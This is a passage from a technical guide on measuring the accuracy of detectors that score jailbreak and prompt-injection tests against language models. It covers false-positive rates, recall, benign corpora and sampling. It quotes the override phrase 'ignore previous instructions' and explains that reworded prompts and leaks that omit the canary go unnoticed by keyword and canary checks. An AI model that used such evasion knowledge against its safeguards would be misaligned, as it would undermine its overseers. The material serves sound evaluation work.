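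That is true of these three misses, but they all occurred on the server with usage limits, which rejected requests above five per second. The limit stopped the attacks before they could work, so the scanner correctly reported nothing and the prediction was wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a scanner misses real failures in exchange for better precision. The server was still not safe against a patient attacker, since it blocked none of the 60 attack prompts that Maiorano sent slowly enough to stay under the limit.

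The perfect precision also covers only part of the scanner. On the fully defended server, the scanner's conventional web-security checks produced 37 findings. Most were false alarms from a check for injection attacks, which flagged the server's refusal message as evidence that an attack had worked. Maiorano left these findings out of the precision figure and noted that a combined total would have hidden the result for the language-model attacks.

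GitHub gives a stronger reason to put precision first. Developers who receive too many false alarms trust the alerts less, spend more time sorting them, and spend less time fixing real problems. A detector with high recall can therefore lead to fewer repairs than one that finds fewer problems but raises fewer false alarms.

The case for favoring recall is that missed failures are harder to correct than false positives. A reviewer can read a false positive and dismiss it, but nobody reviews a failure that the detector passed. An attacker also needs only one success, which is why garak reports hit@k. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, missing one working jailbreak could be much worse than reading a hundred harmless replies.

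Both arguments are about findings that someone will act on. They don't help much with a published failure rate, because a detector understates that rate when its precision is higher than its recall and overstates it when its precision is lower.

### Tuning under a limit on misses

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) turns the preference for recall into a fixed limit on missed attacks. A guardrail is a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs while an application is running, and in this paper a judge model decides whether to block each item. Many hosted models provide no score to set a threshold on, so developers have to tune the judge's instructions instead. The user chooses the largest share of attacks the judge may miss, and the method looks for instructions that let through as many harmless items as possible within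 that limit.

The simpler of their two procedures, CPS, generates 20 sets of instructions from one collection of labelled examples and tests them on another. For each set, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the share of attacks missed. It discards every set whose bound is above the limit, then picks the remaining set that passes the most harmless items. The bound is stricter than usual because one of the 20 sets could easily do well by luck. When an allowed 10% chance of error is split across the 20 sets, even a set that misses no attacks must be tested on at least 51 of them to meet a 10% limit on missed attacks.

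CPS fails if none of its 20 candidates meets the limit. The other procedure, CRISP, keeps rewriting the instructions based on their results. It loosens instructions that meet the limit so that they pass more harmless items, and tightens those that don't. Repeated testing on the same examples could produce instructions that work only on those examples, so CRISP restricts how much information the search gets from the test set.

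Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on prompt-injection attacks, using two judge models, two data sets and three limits on the share of attacks missed. CRISP found acceptable instructions in all 12 combinations and CPS in 8. In all of these cases, the share missed on fresh test data stayed within the limit. More harmless items passed when the limit was looser. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, CRISP's instructions passed 58% of harmless items in one data set at a limit of 10%, and 86% at a limit of 30%.

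In two further tests, the judge screened a model's replies, which is closer to what a scanner does. It looked for leaks of a confidential system prompt in one test and disclosures of sensitive information in the other, with a limit of 30% on misses. The last column of this table applies the error formula to the measured error rates, assuming a model that actually fails in 5% of attempts.

| Test and instructions | Failures missed | Harmless replies flagged | Rate a scanner would report |
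|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, original | 52% | 0% | 2% |
| Disclosure, CPS | 15% | 3% | 7% |
| Disclosure, CRISP | 22% | 4% | 8% |
| Prompt leak, original | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Prompt leak, CPS | 21% | 22% | 25% |
| Prompt leak, CRISP | 8% | 40% | 43% |

With the original instructions for the disclosure test, every output the judge flags is a real failure, but the judge misses more than half of the failures. On the prompt-leak test, all three sets of instructions keep misses within the limit, but a scanner that used any of them would report at least five times the true failure rate. A scanner would therefore also need a limit on false positives, which its maintainers could check on a benign corpus (outputs known to be harmless). Jawad and colleagues leave open how to control both kinds of error at once.

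A limit on the share of failures a detector can miss would help a team that reviews every hit. If reviewers confirm failures in 4% of attempts and the detector misses at most 20% of failures, the true rate is at most 5%, apart from sampling error. Scanner maintainers could also separate tuning from testing. If they rewrite a rubric until it works well on one set of labelled replies, they need a different set to measure its recall.

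The guarantee holds only for data like the labelled examples. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks or in the judge model can invalidate it. Scanner users often test new models and add new attacks, so they would need to label new replies regularly to keep such a guarantee valid.

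## Measuring false alarms on benign outputs

A detector's false-positive rate is easier to measure than its recall because measuring it doesn't require examples of real failures. Every hit on a corpus of benign outputs is a false positive. The harder part is finding benign outputs that resemble the ones in a real scan.

### Running the detector on harmless replies

The maintainer first collects replies and checks that they are harmless, since a harmless prompt can still draw a harmful reply. The detector then scores them with the same threshold, word lists, rubric and judge model as in the scan. The inputs must match too, so a judge that reads the attack prompt next to the reply must also get a prompt here, and garak's encoding detectors need their stored triggers. Without the triggers, those detectors would find nothing and the false-positive rate would be zero. Adding a few known failures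 to the run is an easy way to check that the detector works.

The resulting FPR needs a confidence interval because there are often few hits. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, ran a card-fraud detector on 139,315 legitimate transactions. At one threshold it flagged 13 of them, an FPR of 0.0093%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Even with that many transactions, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the measured rate.

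Maintainers should not measure the FPR on the replies they used for tuning. If someone extends a list of refusal phrases until the detector passes all 300 replies in a corpus, the resulting count of zero is little evidence of how the detector will do on the next 300. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), on detecting manipulated images, goes further and sets the threshold on benign data kept separate from the data used to build the rest of the detector.

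### Three kinds of benign corpus

| Corpus | Example | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to ordinary traffic on the same system | A support bot explains how to return a parcel | Predicting false alarms in live monitoring |
| Safe replies to attack prompts | The bot refuses a DAN prompt and quotes part of it | Estimating the false positives in an ASR |
| Harmless replies that look harmful | The bot explains how to kill a frozen computer process | Finding out what kinds of text the detector misreads |

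A detector's false-positive rate can differ widely between corpora. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that look for hidden instructions in the text an AI agent reads. To get text certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker or language model involved. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

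Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of general text but under 1% of the tool outputs in either benchmark. These detectors screen model inputs, so the figures don't apply to scanners that score replies. But they show that a low FPR on everyday text doesn't guarantee a low FPR on text with a different form.

False-positive rates (FPRs) agree better between two corpora of the same general form, but they can still differ considerably. Detectors with a high FPR on AgentDojo tended to have a high FPR on τ-bench too, but Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of tool outputs in one corpus and 4.8% in the other.

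Scanners usually have their highest FPRs on harmless text that looks harmful. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), another test of injection detectors, found that one fine-tuned classifier flagged at least 15.5% of such text at every threshold that still caught half of the attacks. That figure is useful to whoever maintains the classifier, but it doesn't measure the FPR of a scan, because the benchmark's makers chose the text for its difficulty. Suppose a tenth of the harmless replies in a scan are look-alikes with an FPR of 20%, and the rest have an FPR of 0.5%. The overall FPR is then 2.45%, which can't be calculated without knowing the share of look-alikes. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting separate FPRs for plain and hard benign cases.

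### The corpus that the error formula needs

The false-positive rate (FPR) in the error formula applies to the harmless replies in the scan, so the right corpus for measuring it is safe replies that the model under test gave to the scanner's attack prompts.

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) on ordinary chat can be very misleading, as two of garak's detectors show. MitigationBypass would flag almost every helpful answer in a normal conversation because such answers contain no refusal phrase, so its FPR there would be close to 100% even if it recognised every refusal in the scan. dan.DAN would have an FPR of about zero on ordinary chat, but it flags refusals that quote its trigger strings.

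The false-positive rate also varies between attacks in the same scan. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that put the request into a language with little training data. Keyword matching gave these attacks a mean attack success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model gave them 2.7%. If the judge was roughly right, the keyword rule flagged about 96% of the harmless replies, probably because its refusal phrases were in the wrong language. The false-positive rate can also vary between prompts within a single attack. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) checked a judge on the 20 prompts hardest to jailbreak and found that almost all of the judge's hits on those prompts were false.

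A false-positive rate measured on harmless replies to attacks can still mislead if those replies differ from the ones in the full test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight models by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The detector is a group of language-model judges, tuned to miss few failures. On a set of 859 human-labelled replies to attacks, it missed 16.4% of the failures and flagged 37.9% of the harmless replies. At that false-positive rate, even a model that never failed would have a reported failure rate of 37.9%. The average reported rate under attack was only 18.65%, which suggests that the detector flagged a smaller share of harmless replies in the full test than in the labelled set.

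The measured FPR therefore can't hold for the benchmark's own replies. Unless the detector flags harmless replies more often than real failures, its FPR there was at most 18.65%, less than half the measured figure. When the same models received requests about violent crime with no attack added, the detector flagged only 3 of 192 replies (1.56%). The labelled replies came from a different mix of models and prompts and may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to score. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and plan to label replies from more models.

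The safest source of harmless replies for estimating the FPR is the scan itself, and people only have to read the hits. They count the harmless hits, which are the false positives, and divide that number by the sum of the false positives and the passed replies. This treats every passed reply as harmless, which is wrong but matters little while misses are a small share of the passed replies. At the tuned setting in the earlier example, the detector flags 495 of model A's 10,000 replies, and 95 of those hits are false. The estimate is 95 / (9,505 + 95), or 0.99%, against a true FPR of 1%. For the much more vulnerable model B, it is 0.88%, which is still close.

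A team can keep the replies that people have confirmed as harmless and rescore them after each change to the detector, without anyone rereading them. The collection should include both the replies the detector flagged and those it passed, in their original proportions. If it contained only the old detector's false positives, that detector would have a false-positive rate of 100% on it, and almost any change would look like an improvement.

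### How many harmless replies it takes

Finding no hits does not prove that the FPR is zero. If the true FPR is q, the chance of seeing no hits in n independent replies is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. A team that finds no hits in 300 replies can therefore say with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 1%, and nothing stronger. The upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies. Each hit raises the number needed:

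| Hits found | Replies needed to bound the FPR at 1% | Replies needed to bound it at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

(These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, about 1.2% for no hits in 300.)

Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. Berlin gives a planning rule for a 95% interval of plus or minus a fraction r of the target rate p:

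n ≈ 4 / (r²·p)

A team needs about 1,600 harmless replies to measure a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% to within half its value. For an FPR of 0.1%, it needs about 16,000 for the same precision and 64,000 to get within a quarter. When a team sets a threshold using n benign scores, the method in *A Few Large Shifts* can't guarantee an FPR below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33% when n is 300.

All of these numbers assume independent replies, but garak's five replies per prompt are not independent. If 300 replies come from 60 prompts and the five replies to each prompt always get the same label, the corpus provides only as much information as 60 independent replies, and the bound rises to about 5%.

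Whether 300 replies are enough depends on the reported attack success rate. If that rate is 20%, a false-positive rate between 0 and 1% can explain at most one percentage point of it. If it is 1%, false positives could explain all of it, and the team would need the larger corpus to tell.

### Why precision does not carry over from a test set

The table shows what a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 flags in 100,000 replies from models with different true failure rates.

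| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 1.1% |

Precision falls as the failure rate falls, and it falls much further here than in the 100-reply example. In the last row, 11 out of 12 hits are false and the scanner reports about eleven times the true failure rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same error rates to a defence against fraudulent calls and messages. It recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since people seldom know the real one.

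Test sets for detectors often contain about as many failures as harmless replies. Precision measured on such a set corresponds to the top row of the table, but a scan of a well-defended model belongs near the bottom. A balanced set also makes differences in FPR hard to see. If the detector's FPR were 2% instead of 1%, its precision on the balanced set would drop only from 98.9% to 97.8%, which a small test would probably not detect. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the same change would cut precision from 8% to 4%.

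Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data, though from finance. Their detector searched stock-index futures for the price jumps that follow economic announcements, and official calendars showed which detections were real. On two sets of dates where announcements were common, its precision was 100% and 91%. On a third set, precision was only 18.3%, because only a tenth of the dates had an announcement. Averaging the first two figures would have given a prediction of 95.5%, whereas a calculation from the error rates and the base rate gave 17.7%.

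The set with 91% precision contained only 36 dates without an announcement. The detector flagged 11 of them, a false-positive rate of about 31% that was not apparent from the high precision. Huang and colleagues conclude that testing where real cases are common gives almost no evidence about performance where they are rare.

Detectors for language models also lose precision when the content they look for is rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, one classifier's precision falls from 0.893 to 0.070 as the ratio of harmless to malicious inputs rises from 90:10 to 999:1. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested judge models that look for hidden intentions in other models' outputs. Their precision fell sharply when only 5% of the outputs had such intentions.

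Both the base rate and the mix of harmless cases change between a test set and a scan. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that this mix affected precision as much as the rarity of attacks did, because three of its detectors flagged hard harmless cases more often than plain ones. The type of attack matters too. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many variations of a prompt and needs only one to succeed, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

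A team can apply the false-positive and false-negative rates from a test set to a scan, provided that the replies are similar. It can then use them to calculate the precision for whatever model failure rates seem plausible.

### How JailbreakBench chose its judge

An early example of using benign replies to choose a judge is *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark and leaderboard for jailbreak attacks. It compares six judges on 300 prompt-reply pairs. Attacks produced 200 of these, each labelled by three experts. The other 100 were benign examples from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

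| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama 3 70B as the judge because it agreed with the experts most often, anyone can download its weights, and its false-positive rate was relatively low. They accepted that a cautious judge might understate how well attacks work.

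The percentages are consistent with a set of 110 failures and 190 harmless replies. The harmless replies would then be the 100 XSTest examples plus 90 safe replies to attacks, so each FPR averages over two kinds of text in a proportion that a scan is unlikely to match. Chao and colleagues note that the HarmBench classifier made many of its mistakes on the XSTest examples. Its FPR might have been much lower than 26.8% in a scan that sends only attacks.

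The chosen judge's FPR was clearly lower than 11.6% in use. That rate would give every attack an ASR of at least about 12%, but the benchmark's results include many zeros. One jailbreak template, sent with 100 harmful requests to each of three models, produced no hits in 300 replies. By the calculation above, the judge's FPR on those replies was below about 1%, or somewhat higher if the shared template made the replies alike. The replies were presumably plain refusals, which are much easier to score than XSTest examples.

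garak's Jailbreak detector still uses the JailbreakBench judge's rubric and, by default, the same model. Later tests of the judge have been less favourable. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six evaluation methods on two sets of human-labelled attack replies, running the JailbreakBench prompt on a newer model, a version of Qwen. On one set, the prompt had the lowest F1 of the six, 81.2%, while the HarmBench classifier reached 88.5%. The 2024 comparison ranked these two the other way round, although the change of model may explain part of the difference.

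The other set in the comparison leaves out refusals, so its harmless replies are attempted answers that gave an attacker nothing useful. The JailbreakBench prompt had a precision of 64.7% on this set. Since 73 of the 330 replies were real failures, its FPR works out at about 11.7%. The best method, JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, had an FPR of 3.9%. Mu cautions that each set came from researchers who had also proposed one of the six methods, though JADES did best on both.

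### Thresholds that keep their meaning across releases

A new version of a detector can have a different false-positive rate at the same threshold, because retraining shifts its scores. Cisco, which sells filters that block attacks on AI systems, says a customer who has chosen a setting that blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests should not find after an update that it blocks 1 in 200.

To solve this, the company converts the scores of every new version to a fixed scale, using a method that Berlin sets out in detail. It runs the new detector on a benign corpus and sorts the scores. The raw score that 10% of benign inputs reach becomes 0.10 on the new scale. The score that 1% reach becomes 0.30, the one that 0.1% reach becomes 0.50, and the one that 0.01% reach becomes 0.70. The values in between follow a logarithmic scale. A threshold of 0.50 therefore gives an FPR of about 0.1% in every release,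 even if the raw scores change. In the card-fraud test, the raw score behind 0.50 was only 0.0207, and 0.1005% of new legitimate transactions reached it.

The method needs no examples of attacks, which helps when attackers keep changing tactics. But it fixes only the FPR. Berlin leaves recall to be compared separately, between versions at the same FPR. If a scanner used such scores, the false-positive floor of its ASR would stay at 0.1% across versions, but the ASR could still rise or fall with the detector's recall.

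A scanner's maintainers would also have to calibrate on safe replies to attacks instead of customer traffic, and repeat the work when new models start to refuse in new ways. The method doesn't work with keyword rules or yes-or-no judges, because it needs scores that rank the replies. Cisco says attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic, so even at a threshold of 0.50, about half or more of the alerts would be false.

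### QAtration's benign pass

QAtration is a small open-source scanner for chatbots and agents, written by a single quality-assurance engineer. It has 66 rule-based detectors and no judge model. Before attacking a system, it measures false alarms on that system with a command called "benign", which sends ordinary requests and records which detectors fire. If an attack later triggers a detector that also fires on a fifth of the system's ordinary traffic, the exported results list the breach as a note instead of an error and show how often the detector fires on ordinary traffic.

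The argument is that a detector that flags benign outputs "has not demonstrated anything" when it fires during an attack. This is mostly right for a single hit. If the detector also flags 20% of harmless replies to attacks, a model that never fails would still have about 20 reported breaches in 100 attempts, and someone would have to investigate each one.

Downgrading a detector's hits from errors to notes removes real failures from the error count. Suppose that the model fails in 30 of 100 attempts, and that the detector has a recall of 90% and flags 20% of harmless replies. It flags 27 real failures and 14 harmless replies, or 41 hits in all. Downgrading all of them removes the 27 real failures from the count as well as the 14 false positives. The failure rate calculated from this detector's remaining errors is then 0%. The true rate is 30%, and the unfiltered 41% was closer to it. The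 hits are also stronger evidence together than individually, because the detector would very rarely flag 41 of 100 replies if all of them were harmless. Readers can still find the hits in the notes, but a count of errors leaves them out.

Some hits in the benign pass may also be real failures. A chatbot that reveals part of its confidential instructions to one in five ordinary users has a worse problem than one that does so only under attack. Unless someone reads those hits, the rule counts the leaks as false alarms and downgrades the breaches that would have exposed the problem.

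The benign pass is also limited by its corpus. Ordinary requests rarely produce refusals that quote an attack, so a detector that wrongly flags those quotations would look accurate in the benign pass, and its false positives would still count as errors. A short pass is also imprecise. A detector that fires on 10% of ordinary traffic has about a 13% chance of firing on at least 4 of 20 requests, which would make its false-alarm rate appear to be 20% or higher.

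If developers will work through the list of findings, the downgrade probably saves time overall, as long as someone reads the benign hits once. A failure rate should be calculated from all 41 hits and corrected for the measured false-positive rate, without the downgrade.

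## Measuring the failures a detector misses

A team can estimate a detector's false-positive rate with little loss of accuracy by treating every passed reply as harmless. To estimate recall, however, the team must look for missed failures among those replies. If a scan produces 400 hits and 9,600 passes, a small team can read all the hits, but few teams would read 9,600 passes to find perhaps a hundred misses. Many teams, and some published studies, therefore check only the hits and never measure recall.

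False positives also get more attention because they make a model look worse than it is. Mu measured both false positives and misses in six evaluation methods, but the discussion stresses false positives because they directly inflate the attack success rate (ASR), even though misses deflate it just as directly.

### Scaling up from a sample

Human reviewers can estimate how many failures the detector missed by labeling a random sample of the passes. Suppose they read all 400 hits in the scan above and confirm 320 as real failures. They then read a random sample of 480 of the 9,600 passes and find 6 failures. Each sampled pass represents 20 passes, so the detector missed about 6 × 20 = 120 failures in the whole scan.

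| | Replies | Replies read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 400 | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Passes | 9,600 | 480 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 880 | 326 | 440 |

The estimated recall is 320 out of 440, or 73%, and the estimated true failure rate is 4.4%. The scanner reported 4.0%.

Six misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 44 to 260 misses in the whole scan, so recall could be anywhere from 55% to 88%. Halving the width of that interval would require sampling about four times as many passes.

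Finding no misses in a small sample is even weaker evidence. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judge models that check whether answers agree with their source documents. Reviewers read 31 answers that a judge had passed and that the automatic labels also marked as correct, and they found no missed errors. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of such passes could still contain an error. If 10% of the passes in the scan above were misses, there would be 960 of them, and recall would be only 25%.

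To show that recall is at least 80% in this scan, the team must show that the detector missed at most 80 failures, or 0.83% of the passes. That takes a sample of about 360 passes with no misses. Even a detector with 90% recall would produce that result only about a quarter of the time, so the team should plan to read more. If failures were ten times rarer, the team would need a sample of about 3,700 passes with no misses.

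### Reading more where misses are likely

If the detector gives scores, reviewers can concentrate on passes just below the threshold. In this method, called stratified sampling, the team divides the passes into groups, samples each group at its own rate and scales up each group's misses separately. Here, reviewers again read 480 passes from the same scan, but half of them have borderline scores.

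| Detector's score | Passes | Passes read | Misses found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 600 | 240 | 36 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Under 0.2 | 9,000 | 240 | 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The estimate is about 128 misses, close to the earlier 120, and its standard error falls from about 47 to about 38. The gain is modest because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single low-scoring miss. Scaling by group is essential because a team that ignored the groups would find 37 misses in 480 passes, conclude that the detector had missed 740 failures, and put recall at 30% instead of 71%.

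*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this design to check a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The sample draws heavily from reports the model gave a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, and includes only 25 reports from below 0.30. Reviewers found one miss, which scaled up to an estimated 4.9 misses.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applies the method to attacks that use images. One annotator labelled 250 replies from four experimental conditions, many with scores close to the threshold. The annotator agreed with the judge on 80% of the replies, a figure that partly reflects how many hard cases were in the sample. After scaling, human labels would shift the four attack success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points. The paper concludes that judge errors don't change its findings. The main rankings do hold, but the gap between the conditions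 with the largest downward and upward shifts would change by more than 10 points.

Keyword rules don't produce borderline scores, so their maintainers can group passes by other features, such as attack type or reply length.

### When the sample has too many hits

Researchers often label equal numbers of hits and passes so that they have enough of each. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sampled by the judge's verdict and notes that this leaves precision unaffected, while accuracy would mostly reflect the sampling. Sampling this way also distorts recall, which depends on the ratio of passes to hits.

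*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, checked a detector against human labels for 600 replies to jailbreak attempts. The detector wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless replies (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 real failures (23.6%). It flagged a reply only if all three of its model-based scores cleared their thresholds, which probably explains why its miss rate was so much higher than its false-positive rate.

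All 58 misses came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For these two models, Timm and colleagues had selected 400 replies, roughly balanced between hits and passes. The published counts imply 194 hits, of which 97% were real failures, and 206 passes, of which 28% were. If, for illustration, the detector flagged only 20% of all the replies they sampled from, every 1,000 replies would include about 194 real failures among the 200 hits and 225 among the 800 passes. Recall would then be 46%, not the sample's 76%. A balanced sample overstates recall whenever passes outnumber hits in the full set.

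The other 200 replies were random samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none were real failures according to the final labels. This suggests that failures were rare for these two models, but recall can't be measured on a sample with no failures.

### Mistakes by the people who label

Labelling errors matter more among passes than among hits because few passes are real misses. In the first sample of 480 passes, 474 were harmless. If reviewers had wrongly labelled 1% of those as failures, they would have counted about 11 misses instead of six, nearly doubling the estimate.

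In the FAR.AI check, the first round of labels showed 74 misses, including five from GPT-5.5. Reviewers then relabelled these replies without seeing the detector's verdict or the earlier label. They confirmed 58 as failures and rejected 16, including all five from GPT-5.5. The miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%.

The reviewers relabelled only the replies on which the first human label and the detector disagreed. Any label they changed therefore moved towards the detector's verdict, so the second round could only improve the detector's apparent accuracy. Relabelling some of the replies on which the two agreed would have shown whether people and the detector had made the same mistakes.

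A labelled sample also gives little evidence about attacks it leaves out. Maple and colleagues added two attacks to the MLCommons benchmark after choosing its labelled sample, so the miss rate they measured doesn't cover those two. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 replies and largely agreed on the final verdicts, but a single reviewer labelled the rest.

### Four detectors on the same 596 replies

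Gao's comparison shows how recall can affect a reported rate. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three general chat models on 596 replies from the set used to validate that classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority label as correct.

Gao gives precision and recall but not the failure rate that each detector would report, which can be calculated. Qwen2.5-7B caught 47 real failures with a recall of 0.174, so there were about 47 / 0.174 = 270 real failures, or 45% of the replies. The counts for the other two chat models give nearly the same total. Qwen2.5-7B's precision was 0.940, so it flagged 47 / 0.940 = 50 replies and would report a failure rate of 8%.

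The last three columns of this table are calculations from Gao's figures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | FPR | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% | 8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% | 3% |

The same replies could therefore have a reported failure rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the detector. A maintainer who measured only false alarms would choose Qwen2.5-3B, which wrongly flagged about 2 of 326 harmless replies but missed about 254 of the 270 failures.

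Multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by precision, as Gao advises, works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose rate falls from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result is still 8%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correction lowers the rate from 36% to 29%, making it less accurate.

Multiplying by precision doesn't restore the misses, so a full correction must also divide by recall. Gao recommends publishing both figures.

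Dividing by recall gives 45% for all four detectors, but only because Gao measured recall on these same replies. On a new scan, a very low recall would make the result unstable. Qwen2.5-3B caught only 16 of about 270 failures, so its recall could plausibly be between 3.5% and 9.5%. With the same 3% hit rate and the same precision on a new scan, the true failure rate could be between about 28% and 77%.

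The comparison is a single-author study of one dataset. The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the dataset was built to validate that classifier. The three chat models are small open models with untuned prompts, and two are from the same family. A larger model might have missed far fewer failures.

At least one larger judge made the opposite error. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge the safety of AI agents that remember earlier tasks. Compared with human labels, the judge's recall was between 0.95 and 1.00 and its precision between 0.50 and 0.69. On the replies that drew on memory, it made 112 false positives and 2 misses. Recall therefore differs between model judges, so a team has to measure it for its own judge and prompt. A judge's verdict can also change with wording that leaves the harmful content intact, so recall measured on one style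 of reply may not hold for another.

### Failures in a form the detector doesn't search for

Detectors that search for exact text often combine a very low FPR with low recall. The clearest example is a canary, a random string that testers hide in a model's instructions or data. If the string appears in a reply, the model has leaked it. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), each canary has 16 characters from a set of 32, which allows about 10²⁴ combinations, so a harmless reply will practically never contain the canary by accident. But a model can leak confidential text without repeating the canary, and the detector misses those leaks.

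Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested canary checks on a GPT-3.5 chat application, using 11,000 attack prompts they had confirmed would make the model reveal its instructions. Two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, each put a random word in front of those instructions and raised an alarm if the word appeared in a reply. Vigil's check caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most about 1% of any type of leak. A scanner that relied on Vigil's check would have reported an attack success rate of 0% even though every attack had worked.

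The model had repeated its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that it didn't treat the canary as part of the instructions, and that the symbols around Vigil's canary made it look like a code comment. They then added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that the canary was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff's check then caught 72% of leaks on average, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the type of attack. But the added sentence also changes the application under test, which might then leak more or less often.

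Keyword rules showed the same pattern when screening attack prompts. Rebuff's phrase matching raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary prompts but recognised only 33% of the attacks. Vigil's rules recognised 25%. They searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and missed prompts that used the word "disobey". These rules screen prompts, but a rule that searches replies for fixed phrases can miss differently worded failures in the same way.

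A rule that searches for refusals also misses failures in which the model refuses and then complies. For example, garak's MitigationBypass will pass a reply that begins "I can't help with that, but" and then gives the harmful instructions, as long as the opening matches a phrase on its list. FAR.AI instructed labellers to count such replies as failures.

*CanaryBench* (2026), which tests whether published summaries of user conversations reveal private details, counts a leak only if a planted string appears word for word. The paper calls this definition "intentionally strict" because it focuses on unambiguous exposure. The resulting leak rate is a sound minimum, but a summary that reveals the same private facts in other words would count as safe.

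Maintainers can make an exact-match detector catch more leaks while keeping its FPR low. The detector in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* removes spaces and punctuation before it searches, so it catches a secret with hyphens between the letters. It also tries to decode Base64 once. It would still miss a secret that the model wrote backwards, wrote in lower case or encoded twice in Base64.

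The MLCommons detector decodes replies in formats such as Base64 or ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and then has language models judge what they mean. Maple and colleagues still found one attack whose replies the detector couldn't judge properly, and left it out of the results. Leaving it out is better than counting its missed failures as passes, but the published average then covers only attacks the detector can judge properly.

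Judge models can catch reworded text that a string search misses, provided they have the information they need. *LLM as a Judge* (Burton, Shala and Das) describes tests at the security company Trend Micro in which GPT-4o failed to recognise a leaked set of instructions until the testers gave it the original to compare. It could then match the two by meaning.

In another test, a model recommended installing a Python package called "mlj", which is the name of a machine-learning framework for a different language, Julia. The judge, GPT-4, didn't notice the error. Burton and colleagues solved this by having a model list the packages in each reply and then looking them up in the official registry. The lookup catches invented names, but a malicious package registered under such a name would still pass.

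A random sample of passes may contain few replies in these unusual forms. If a scan includes encoding attacks, the team can group the passes from those attacks separately, read more of them, and estimate the group's total misses from that sample.

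## Scoring the same outputs with a second detector

Labelling replies by hand is slow, so a team may want a quicker check first. It can score the model's existing replies again with a different detector and count how often the two sets of labels differ. Any change in the ASR then comes from the scoring, because the attack prompts and replies are the same.

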